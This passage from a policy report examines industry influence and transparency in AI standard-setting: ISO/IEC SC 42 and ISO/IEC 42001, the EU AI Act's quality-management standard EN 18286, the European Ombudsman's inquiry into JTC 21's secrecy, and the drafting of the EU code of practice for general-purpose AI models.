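Each participating country has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as the United States'. If 50 participating countries and no observers vote on a draft, 13 countries with technical objections can stop it. To block a standard, a company would have to persuade many more national committees in ISO/IEC than in CEN, where three large countries can be enough.

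The record of one meeting suggests that the United States does not always get its way. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists the countries that objected to each decision. The United States objected to holding ballots on four proposed standards, and SC 42 agreed to hold all four. By the following September, its work programme included at least two of the subjects, a way of describing machine-learning models and guidance on the quality of generative AI's output. The resolutions give no reasons for the objections, and a company that failed to persuade the United States may have persuaded another country. Still, the outcome is some evidence against the idea that American companies run the subcommittee.

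The American position comes from a committee of INCITS, a US standards developer that charges its members an annual fee. In spring 2024, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle among the committee's members. It also listed NIST, the Food and Drug Administration, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but this is weak evidence that they stayed away. Google was not on it either, yet INCITS's *AI* page shows that a Google employee was the committee's vice chair at about that time. The other officers came from Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and the company CertientAI. CertientAI's chief executive, Rohit Israni, still chaired the committee in June 2026, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier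 AI Risk Management* (2026).

Not every national committee is led by a large company. Olivier Blais, the founder of Moov AI, chaired Canada's in 2024 and wrote a guide to ISO/IEC 42001 for small businesses (Blais (2024), in *ISO/IEC 42001 AI management system*).

Civil society has a smaller role in SC 42 than in JTC 21. Camille Dornier, formerly of BEUC, pointed out that ISO and IEC do not automatically admit the EU's four Annex III organisations, and that taking part in both places would double the resources they need. ISO nevertheless lists two of the four, ETUC and Small Business Standards, as liaison organisations, along with Consumers International. It does not list ANEC or ECOS.

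SC 42 reports more than 800 experts but does not publish their employers, so it is unclear how far industry outnumbers these groups. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore used a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. People who had worked in both committees, and so could compare them, told the Observatory that SC 42 was almost entirely Big Tech, though this is an impression rather than a count.

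### Who chairs, convenes and edits

Wael William Diab has chaired SC 42 since it began in 2017, and his term runs to the end of 2027. In September 2026 ANSI listed him as vice president for AI and internet-of-things standardisation and strategy at Futurewei Technologies, which Corporate Europe Observatory describes as Huawei's research and development arm. SC 42 lists him under the United States, which shows that an expert's listed country can be a poor guide to who pays them.

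Five working groups write most of the standards that SC 42 develops alone. In September 2025 Ireland supplied the convenors of two of them, on foundational standards and on trustworthiness, and the United States, Japan and China supplied one each. SC 42 lists only the convenors' countries. Corporate Europe Observatory looked into their employers in January 2025 and found that the convenors included people from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Two of the five groups changed convenor at the start of 2025, so some of these people may no longer hold the posts.

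A Microsoft employee may soon chair ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2026 the chair-elect was Laura Lindsay. Two years earlier, INCITS's *EB* page had listed her as a Microsoft employee and the chair of the INCITS board.

Marta Janczarski was the editor of ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory identified her as a Microsoft employee and reported that she was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European standard. SC 42 has since made her the 2025 to 2027 convenor of its foundational standards working group, which produced ISO/IEC 42001.

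The editor may have joined Microsoft after much of the drafting was over, so her job there does not show that Microsoft put its own employee in charge of the text from the start. RegHorizon's *Marta Janczarski*, a short biography from around the time of her election as editor, describes her as a Canadian expert who had advised companies, academics and public bodies on behalf of the Standards Council of Canada. By January 2024 the editor was on Ireland's national committee, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

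Another Microsoft employee, Peter Deussen, edited a closely related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management. SC 42 had named him editor by October 2020, and he gave a Microsoft address when he presented the subcommittee's work at a conference two years later (Deussen (2022), in *Overview & major standardization achievements of the International Standardization Committee*). In October 2024 SC 42 reappointed him as editor of ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's impact. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards that overlapped with JTC 21's work, and six of them represented companies.

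### What the standard asks of a company

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls the AI it develops or uses. Both a hospital that buys diagnostic software and a frontier developer can apply the standard. NSAI, the Irish standards body, summarises the standard's subjects as governance, risk management, transparency, accountability, data quality and controls over a system's life cycle.

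A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 first decides which parts of the business the management system will cover. Its leaders approve an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. Staff then look for risks, compare them with criteria the company has chosen, and decide how to treat those that exceed the criteria. They must also assess how the AI could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. It then audits itself, reports the results to management and corrects what went wrong.

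An outside auditor can certify that the company does all this. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states, in its answer on whether a person can be certified, that the auditor assesses only the management system. In practice, the auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records. The auditor does not have to measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions, and the standard sets no limit on that rate.

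Two developers can therefore hold the same certificate while one sells a much riskier model than the other. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. During that time a developer could replace its model several times and keep the certificate, as long as each replacement went through the procedures.

A management standard can still be useful. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to list its AI systems and make someone responsible for them, and a company that does neither is unlikely to notice a problem. An expert active in SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying often left international texts with recommendations only, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money", but ISO/IEC 42001 does have requirements that an auditor can check. Most of them concern what the company does rather than what its AI does.

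In July 2025, nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what bodies that certify AI management systems must know and do. Certifiers had worked without these rules until then.

### The push to use it in Europe

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. This must include written procedures for designing and testing the AI system, managing its data and risks, monitoring its performance after sale and reporting serious incidents. A company that already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have wanted it to count towards meeting this requirement.

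The expert active in both committees said there had been "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. Corporate Europe Observatory did not name the expert or the companies, and nobody has published the proposals or the minutes. The outcome is better documented. After an argument that delayed the start of the work by more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to write a European standard by going through the subject line by line. The drafters would follow international standards where they could and depart from them where the Act required it.

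Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, gave one reason for resisting. ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, while the Act is about products, and he thought the two did not fit together very well. Article 17 of the Act also requires a company to organise itself in a certain way, but for a different purpose. The quality management system it requires is meant to make sure that each high-risk system the provider sells meets the legal requirements, and a regulator can act against the product if it doesn't. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company chooses its own objectives for AI and shows that it manages itself accordingly.

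The other objection was about the meaning of risk. ISO's general standard on risk management, which is older than SC 42, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are usually the objectives of the organisation assessing the risk, and they can include profit. An uncertain gain counts as a risk, as does an uncertain loss. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 specifies harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

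### One hiring system, two results

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the definition. A company sells software that recommends job applicants for interview. It tests the software on 5,000 men and 5,000 women who are equally qualified. The software recommends 1,000 of the men (20%) and 700 of the women (14%), so about 300 women miss an interview they would have had at the men's rate.

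Retraining the model would cost €500,000. The company's lawyers put the chance of a successful lawsuit at 5% and the cost of losing at €2 million, so the expected loss is €100,000. The company's written rule is to accept a risk when removing it would cost more than the expected loss. It therefore keeps the software as it is, records the decision and sets a date to review it. If risk means risk to the company's objectives, the decision is reasonable and the system passes.

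Under the Act, the relevant risk is the harm to the women, which is close to certain because the test has already measured it. It affects their right not to suffer discrimination and possibly their income. The €500,000 and 5% figures don't measure how likely or severe that harm is. The Act doesn't set an acceptable gap, so someone still has to judge what is acceptable. A gap of six percentage points between equally qualified groups would be hard to defend when the provider knows how to reduce it, and on that judgement the system fails.

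The example slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A company must assess the consequences for individuals and society and take them into account when it assesses risk. A conscientious company would have found the 300 women and might have set itself a stricter rule. But the standard leaves the choice of rule to the company, so an auditor who finds that the company considered the women, applied its rule and kept the records may have no ground for refusing a certificate.

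The expert active in both committees warned that under the ISO/IEC definition, companies could inappropriately "balance off profit against human rights". The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 looked at it with a law in mind.

That last remark counts against the simplest account of regulatory capture. AI companies did not invent the definition to weaken the Act. ISO and IEC expect their committees to use it, and it suits ISO's original purpose of helping an organisation manage its own affairs. If companies did something wrong, they did it by pressing for the definition to be used in a law with a different purpose. A company might have done that simply because it had already paid for the certificate.

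### The Commission's answer

The European Commission agreed with the critics, writing in January 2025 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not align with the Act, partly because ISO understood risk as organisational risk. It repeated this finding in more detail in its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry. The Commission said it had examined whether the standard could cover Article 17 and had found it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the two management systems.

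This was advice to the drafters while they were still working, but the Commission would probably not have cited a standard that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged.

JTC 21 instead wrote EN 18286, whose full title, according to Portail Qualité, is *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

A committee with many industry members and a public authority both rejected the proposal to use ISO/IEC 42001, which some companies reportedly wanted, even though a Microsoft employee, Janczarski, was the editor in both places. There is no evidence that she favoured using the international text. Still, the case suggests that employing a standard's editor does not guarantee a company the result it wants.

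EN 18286 may still include parts of ISO/IEC 42001, because of the agreement to align with international standards where possible. Both texts are now on sale, so a researcher could compare them clause by clause. People outside the committee cannot do this with the drafts.

### The case for international alignment

People who wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 argued, reasonably, that a company selling the same product in Europe, Japan and Canada would rather have one management system and one audit than three of each. Europe normally accepts this reasoning. 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions from IEC, according to December 2023 figures from the two bodies, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. CEN and CENELEC's agreements with ISO and IEC prioritise cooperation, provided that the international standards meet European legal and market requirements.

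Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties thinks that international standards are most useful to companies working in several jurisdictions and do little for small ones. He is probably right about small firms that sell only in their own country. But a small exporter is less able than Microsoft to afford duplicate audits, so it benefits from international standards too.

The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that some international standards might still suit Europe, partly because European experts had helped write them with European law in mind. CEN and CENELEC can adopt such a standard and submit it for assessment like any other. SC 42 and JTC 21 also still work together. In 2025 they and an IEC subcommittee were planning a joint ballot on specifications for AI in safety functions, such as stopping a machine before it injures someone.

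A sensible test for reusing an international standard under a law is whether it was written for a similar purpose. Vocabulary, test methods and event log formats usually work across jurisdictions with little loss. Rules about which risks a company may accept are harder to reuse because legislatures disagree about them, and a committee that adopts such a rule also adopts someone else's political judgment.

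### What a developer's certificate covers

Outside the Act, AI companies use ISO/IEC 42001 as a credential to show customers. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, an auditing firm, had certified its AI management system. Anthropic said it was one of the first frontier developers to receive the certificate, and presented the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of its AI. It mentioned the certificate alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to apply as its models become more dangerous. Google has also obtained a certificate, for AI services it sells through its cloud business.

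Anthropic's wording is accurate, since an outside firm, Schellman, did check that the framework existed and that staff used it. But a customer could easily take the wording to mean that Schellman tested Claude for dangerous capabilities or judged the thresholds in the scaling policy to be strict enough, and the certificate shows neither. Schellman issued the certificate about six months before SC 42 published its requirements for certifiers.

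A company chooses which activities and services to submit for audit, so a certificate for its cloud business may not cover the research group that trains the underlying model. That may be enough for a buyer of cloud services, who mainly wants to know that somebody handles complaints and keeps records. Someone worried about what the next model can do would need the results of tests on that model.

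Neither company's certificate gives it a presumption of conformity with Article 17, for which it would have to follow EN 18286.

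## The European Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy in AI standard-setting

CEN and CENELEC do not publish most of the documents that could show whether companies weakened a European AI standard. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman can criticise an institution and suggest changes but cannot give it orders. The Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so the complaint was about the European Commission, which requests the standards and decides whether to cite them.

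### From the complaint to the Commission's reply

Corporate Europe Observatory had already asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It made the request on 12 May 2025 under the EU's law on public access to documents. On the same day it sent the Commission a paper in which an outside lawyer argued that the EU's rule-of-law principles apply to the drafting of harmonised standards.

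The Observatory went to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered. The Commission replied on 28 August that it had no documents showing affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The Observatory could also have asked the Commission to reconsider, which applicants must do before they can go to court, but it did not.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including any reviews of the drafts and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems.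 She also objected to the Commission's January 2025 statement that it was not responsible for what standards organisations produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission complained that the quotation left out its mention of its power to refuse a standard. But its position now differed noticeably from the one Anjinho had criticised. It accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and said only that the technical content was up to the standards organisations.

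### What is open and what is closed

The Commission attached to its reply a statement from CEN and CENELEC on their rules. Together, the two documents describe fairly fully what outsiders can see.

| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Rules of procedure and work programme | Anyone, online |
| Draft at the Enquiry stage | Anyone, through a national standards body, sometimes for a fee |
| Finished standard | Anyone who buys it; once the Commission has cited it, people can also ask the Commission for access |
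| Earlier drafts and experts' contributions | Organisations taking part in the work |
| Agendas and minutes | Participants |
| List of JTC 21's members | People with access to the committee's online folders |
| Experts' employers and consultants' clients | Nobody, from the online platform: it gives only the national body that appointed each expert |
| Results of the 2025 diversity questionnaire | People with access to the platform |

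CEN and CENELEC say they have told the public more about this work than is customary. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and about 500 people subscribed to its inclusiveness newsletter at the time of the reply. Readers can use the newsletter to follow which drafts are late, but it cannot describe what is in them. In December 2025 ETUC told readers that all ongoing projects were confidential and that they should ask their national standards body for details. The inclusiveness task group's proposals for making the committee more inclusive are also on the closed platform.

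Two sets of rules keep the process closed. CEN and CENELEC's Internal Regulations restrict working documents to participating organisations. Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the standards, the right to exploit their contributions. An expert may still use the same material elsewhere as long as this does not harm those sales. A company that gave JTC 21 its internal testing policy could therefore probably publish that policy too, which would let outsiders compare it with the finished standard.

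The other set of rules is a code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting. Participants who use information that is not in the official minutes must not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. There are good reasons to limit repeating who said what, since people may compromise more easily when nobody will quote them. But this rule does not seem to stop CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of members and their employers. In January 2025 the European Commission had instead cited data protection and copyright as reasons to keep such material within the committee.

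### The two court rulings

The dispute over secrecy depends largely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began with an Irish builder who sued a supplier over defective stone. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private organisation had written. The Court held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. One of its reasons was that the Commission subjects the work of standards organisations to "detailed monitoring" and checks the result before publishing a reference to it. ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) called on the EU to further clarify the legal nature of harmonised standards and to strengthen the Commission's control over them.

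In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the organisation that sells them. EU law allows such a refusal unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Court found that there was one, because the standards formed part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law is.

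The ruling did not make every harmonised standard free to read online. People still had to apply for the texts they wanted, which could be slow. One applicant asked for a list of standards in May 2024, less than three months after the judgment, and asked for reconsideration that November. The European Commission (2025) replied the following year.

### Do the rulings reach drafts and minutes?

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if harmonised standards are law, the process of writing them must be open too. The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, so the 2024 ruling does not apply before then. It added that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not law either. The Commission concluded that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial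 interests.

The argument about timing seems right. In its June 2025 request, the European Commission tied the presumption of conformity to the published reference, and nobody needs to read a draft to know what the law currently requires.

This argument now supports openness for one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. By the Commission's own reasoning, the 2024 ruling has covered that standard since the Commission cited it in October 2026, so members of the public should be able to obtain the text without buying it.

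The Commission's conclusion about drafts and minutes is less convincing. The Court found an overriding public interest in knowing the law, but even if that interest does not extend to minutes, another might. Anjinho made this point in a letter to the Commission's president on 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the Court had taken no position on whether an overriding public interest might justify disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

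One such interest could be the public's chance to object while the text can still change. Parliaments publish bills partly for this reason, even though a bill has no legal force either. The comparison is imperfect because parliaments, unlike standards bodies, do not sell their texts to fund their work. The Commission also pointed to the public Enquiry, but this is a weaker answer now that the fast-track lets JTC 21 postpone dealing with comments.

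The commercial argument is much stronger for some documents than for others. A late draft can substitute for the finished standard, so giving it away could reduce a national body's sales. Publishing a list of who attended a meeting seems unlikely to have that effect. Data protection is a better reason to withhold the list, because names are personal data. But CEN and CENELEC could avoid most of this problem by publishing only the number of experts from each employer, although a small firm's only expert might still be recognisable.

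A change in the law could also weaken the argument that only a finished, cited standard has legal effect. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission's October 2026 proposal for new standardisation rules would let companies use "interim outputs" to support conformity. If the Parliament and the Council agree, some texts might have legal effect before the standard is complete, and the public would have a stronger claim to see them.

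### Whether the Commission has the documents

EU institutions only have to consider releasing documents they hold. The Commission told Anjinho that when Corporate Europe Observatory made its request in May 2025, the department responsible for AI held no documents with information about JTC 21's membership or ongoing work.

This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same reply. Commission officials had reviewed all the draft standards three months before the request. By February 2026, five people in the unit that supervises the AI Act and a few other officials could log in to JTC 21's folders, and the main folder contained a list of members.

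The Commission may have meant only that it had not downloaded the documents the Observatory wanted. The list does not show experts' employers, and the Observatory had not asked for the drafts. But if officials can read a file on CEN's platform without holding it, the Commission can supervise the committee closely and still have little to disclose. In her April letter, Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted her staff to ask how the Commission would handle requests for documents about the drafting process and whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

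### Rules for expert groups

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to introduce rules similar to those for its own expert groups, which advise it on legislation and policy. It made four demands:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- Consultants should publicly declare their interests and the clients they represent.
- Minutes and working documents should be public.
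- The Commission should do more to balance the interests represented.

The Commission rejected the comparison. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission said that under the same rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part in JTC 21, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. It also said that standards organisations are private and decide their own procedures, and that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

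The point about expertise is a good reason not to copy the rules in full. A committee on testing AI systems would probably write worse tests if none of its members had built such a system. But none of the four demands would bar people with a conflict of interest. Anjinho had asked about conflict-of-interest rules as part of the package, so the Commission could fairly discuss them, but its answer did not address disclosure separately.

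The objection would largely not apply to publishing affiliations. A Microsoft engineer could still sit on the committee, edit a draft and argue for Microsoft's preferred wording, but the other participants and the public would know where the engineer worked. Some national bodies already publish the membership of their AI committees, and companies still join them.

To list experts' employers, CEN and CENELEC would have to collect the names, which are not on the platform, and keep them up to date. Experts take part in a personal capacity, and some might object to a list that makes them look like delegates of their employers. A consultant's entry would reveal very little without the client's name, so the demand that consultants disclose their clients is important. It is harder to meet, however, because their contracts may require confidentiality.

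A list of employers would help settle whether industry has a majority on JTC 21, but not what companies achieved there. CEN and CENELEC could help answer the second question by publishing the comments on each draft and the committee's responses, without naming individuals. The Commission's objection about conflicts of interest does not apply to these documents either, although the commercial objection does.

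### How much control the Commission has

The Commission also argued that it already had enough safeguards to make sure the finished standards comply with EU law.

The Commission's observers in JTC 21 cannot vote, but they can warn the drafters of problems, including in the groups that coordinate the standards and discuss inclusiveness. The Commission believes these warnings catch problems earlier than the outside consultants it used to rely on, who often found that a standard was not good enough only after the committee had finished it. The February 2025 review was also meant to catch problems early. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part.

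The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard. If a member state or the European Parliament formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write its own common specifications, but it said it might publish guidance to help companies while the standards were delayed.

The Commission's finding that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act shows that this supervision is real and that its officials are willing to give the committee unwelcome advice. The Commission also says it has improved its procedures since *James Elliott*. It now publishes references to standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation, and has written guidance for the officials who check standards. It lists a handbook on standardisation as another improvement, but the edition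 it cites is from 2015, the year before the judgment.

Rejecting a standard is harder than it looks, because if the Commission refuses to cite one, companies have no harmonised standard to follow until someone writes a replacement. Refusal causes more disruption as the date on which the law applies gets closer. The Commission also requested the standards and is waiting for them. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* says the Commission stressed the urgency of the overdue standards at JTC 21's meeting in November 2025. Officials who want a standard quickly may be more forgiving of a weak clause, though there is no evidence that this happened with EN 18286.

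Formal objections have a similar weakness. They come after the Commission has cited the standard, and the Commission itself rules on them. Consumer groups and trade unions cannot file one, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

All these checks compare the text with the law. The Commission could therefore do its job properly and still cite a standard in which the committee had chosen, from several lawful options, the one a group of companies preferred. Outsiders would need to see the rejected options to notice this, but those options are recorded in the closed documents.

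### The decision

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, that it meaningfully reviewed the standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation.

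The Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that transparency is important in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make standards organisations more open, and suggested several ways to do this, which the summary does not list.

The decision answers the complaint that the Commission had failed to supervise the process properly. Anjinho's staff inspected documents the public cannot see, including material from the standards organisations, so her finding deserves more weight than the Commission's own account. Critics can no longer plausibly claim that nobody outside JTC 21 checks its work.

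Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission, but she could not judge whether CEN and CENELEC are open enough. Her call for more transparency suggests that she was not satisfied with the present arrangements. Only a court can give a binding ruling on whether the public has a right to see minutes and lists of participants, and somebody would first have to request the documents, ask the Commission to reconsider a refusal and then sue.

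The Commission may well follow the suggestions. EU institutions accepted 78% of the Ombudsman's suggestions, according to figures from Anjinho in Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). But that figure covers all kinds of cases, and many presumably concerned things an institution can change by itself. Here the Commission could do everything Anjinho suggested and still fail to persuade CEN and CENELEC.

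The European Commission has some leverage over CEN and CENELEC. It could ask them to break down their experts by type of employer in their six-monthly reports, and publish the results. It also helps to fund them, and could make openness a condition of future grants. They can refuse a request for standards if they dislike its terms, but they would then lose work that gives their standards much of their legal importance.

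Legislation would be more reliable. The existing regulation (European Union, 2012) describes standardisation as a "flexible and transparent platform" for reaching consensus, but this phrase is in the preamble and refers to consensus among the participants. The October proposal would replace that regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The Commission published it seven weeks before Anjinho's decision, so her suggestions came too late for the original text. The Parliament and the Council can still amend the proposal to require standards organisations to publish their experts' affiliations.

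## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk systems, but frontier developers mostly sell general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, working outside CEN and CENELEC, wrote the first detailed version of those rules.

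### Why a code came before a standard

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the Article 55 duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the code.

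These duties applied from 2 August 2025, a year after the Act came into force. A formal standard would probably have come too late, as JTC 21's delays have since shown. Article 56 therefore provided for codes of practice, which were to be ready by 2 May 2025. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, explains that this deadline was meant to give the Commission time to approve or reject the code.

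Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on the code to show that it complies until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that its own method is adequate. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as unique to harmonised standards.

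### How the experts drafted it

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to run four working groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. The chairs and vice-chairs decided the wording, and participants could comment but not vote. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged whether the finished code was adequate.

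Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). A consultation before the first draft drew 427 submissions, and a survey on that draft drew 354. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline.

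Anyone could read all three drafts online for free, which is much more access than JTC 21 allows. But only registered participants and observers could send written comments, and they had until 30 March 2025 to do so on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The public then saw no new text until July.

### Workshops for the companies

Only providers had a series of workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's justification was that providers were the code's main addressees. In its call for participants, which the picture-agency association CEPIC reposted, the AI Office said it would make these discussions transparent, for example by giving the minutes to everyone in the plenary.

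*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, is the fullest criticism of this arrangement. The two groups interviewed insiders and read confidential lobbying papers. They found that nearly 400 organisations had a place in the process, but only a little over 30 of them were on a reported list of those invited to the provider workshops. Fifteen of those listed were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

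The other organisations had to rely on plenaries and working-group meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

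Sources told the two groups that the minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible. The timing fits the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which mentions civil society workshops only as something the chairs were planning.

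The groups also objected to three consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had received a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A careless or biased summary could weaken a participant's argument, but the groups gave no example of this happening. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman.

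Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They did not name the companies, but they were well placed to hear of this because Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a non-profit active on the AI Act.

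The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's questions before the report came out. In the second draft, the chairs wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. In July 2025, they wrote that the safety chapter incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They did not address the missing minutes in either statement. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and also gave providers direct access.

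The main complaint is well founded, since the Commission announced the separate workshops. Drafters can reasonably ask developers whether a test is feasible, but that does not explain why rights groups had to wait until the third draft for a similar meeting, or why the minutes could not be circulated. Still, company employees did not draft the code, although they can draft standards in JTC 21.

Companies also had leverage that they lack in JTC 21, because the code was voluntary and the Commission wanted them to sign it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". Meta and Google both cast doubt on their participation while the chairs were still drafting. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to Euronews (2025). But the companies' leverage was limited, because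 the Act would still apply to a company that refused to sign, and the Commission could set common rules itself if the code failed, as the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out.

### What changed in the text

Because the drafts are public, outsiders can compare them with what companies wanted. Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which proposes specific amendments, is one of the most useful documents for this. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister). The table compares four of Microsoft's requests, and an earlier one that Google also made, with the final code.

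| Subject | What the company asked for | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Make them optional | Required, with two exceptions |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination (Google and Microsoft, on the second draft) | Move it to the optional risks | Not among the four risks every signatory must assess |
| Harmful manipulation | Take it off the main list of risks | Still on the list |
| Near misses | Drop the duty to track and report them | No separate duty to report them, but they can trigger a new risk assessment |
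| Qualifications of in-house evaluators | Remove the detailed requirements | Kept as "indicative", with several alternatives to a PhD |

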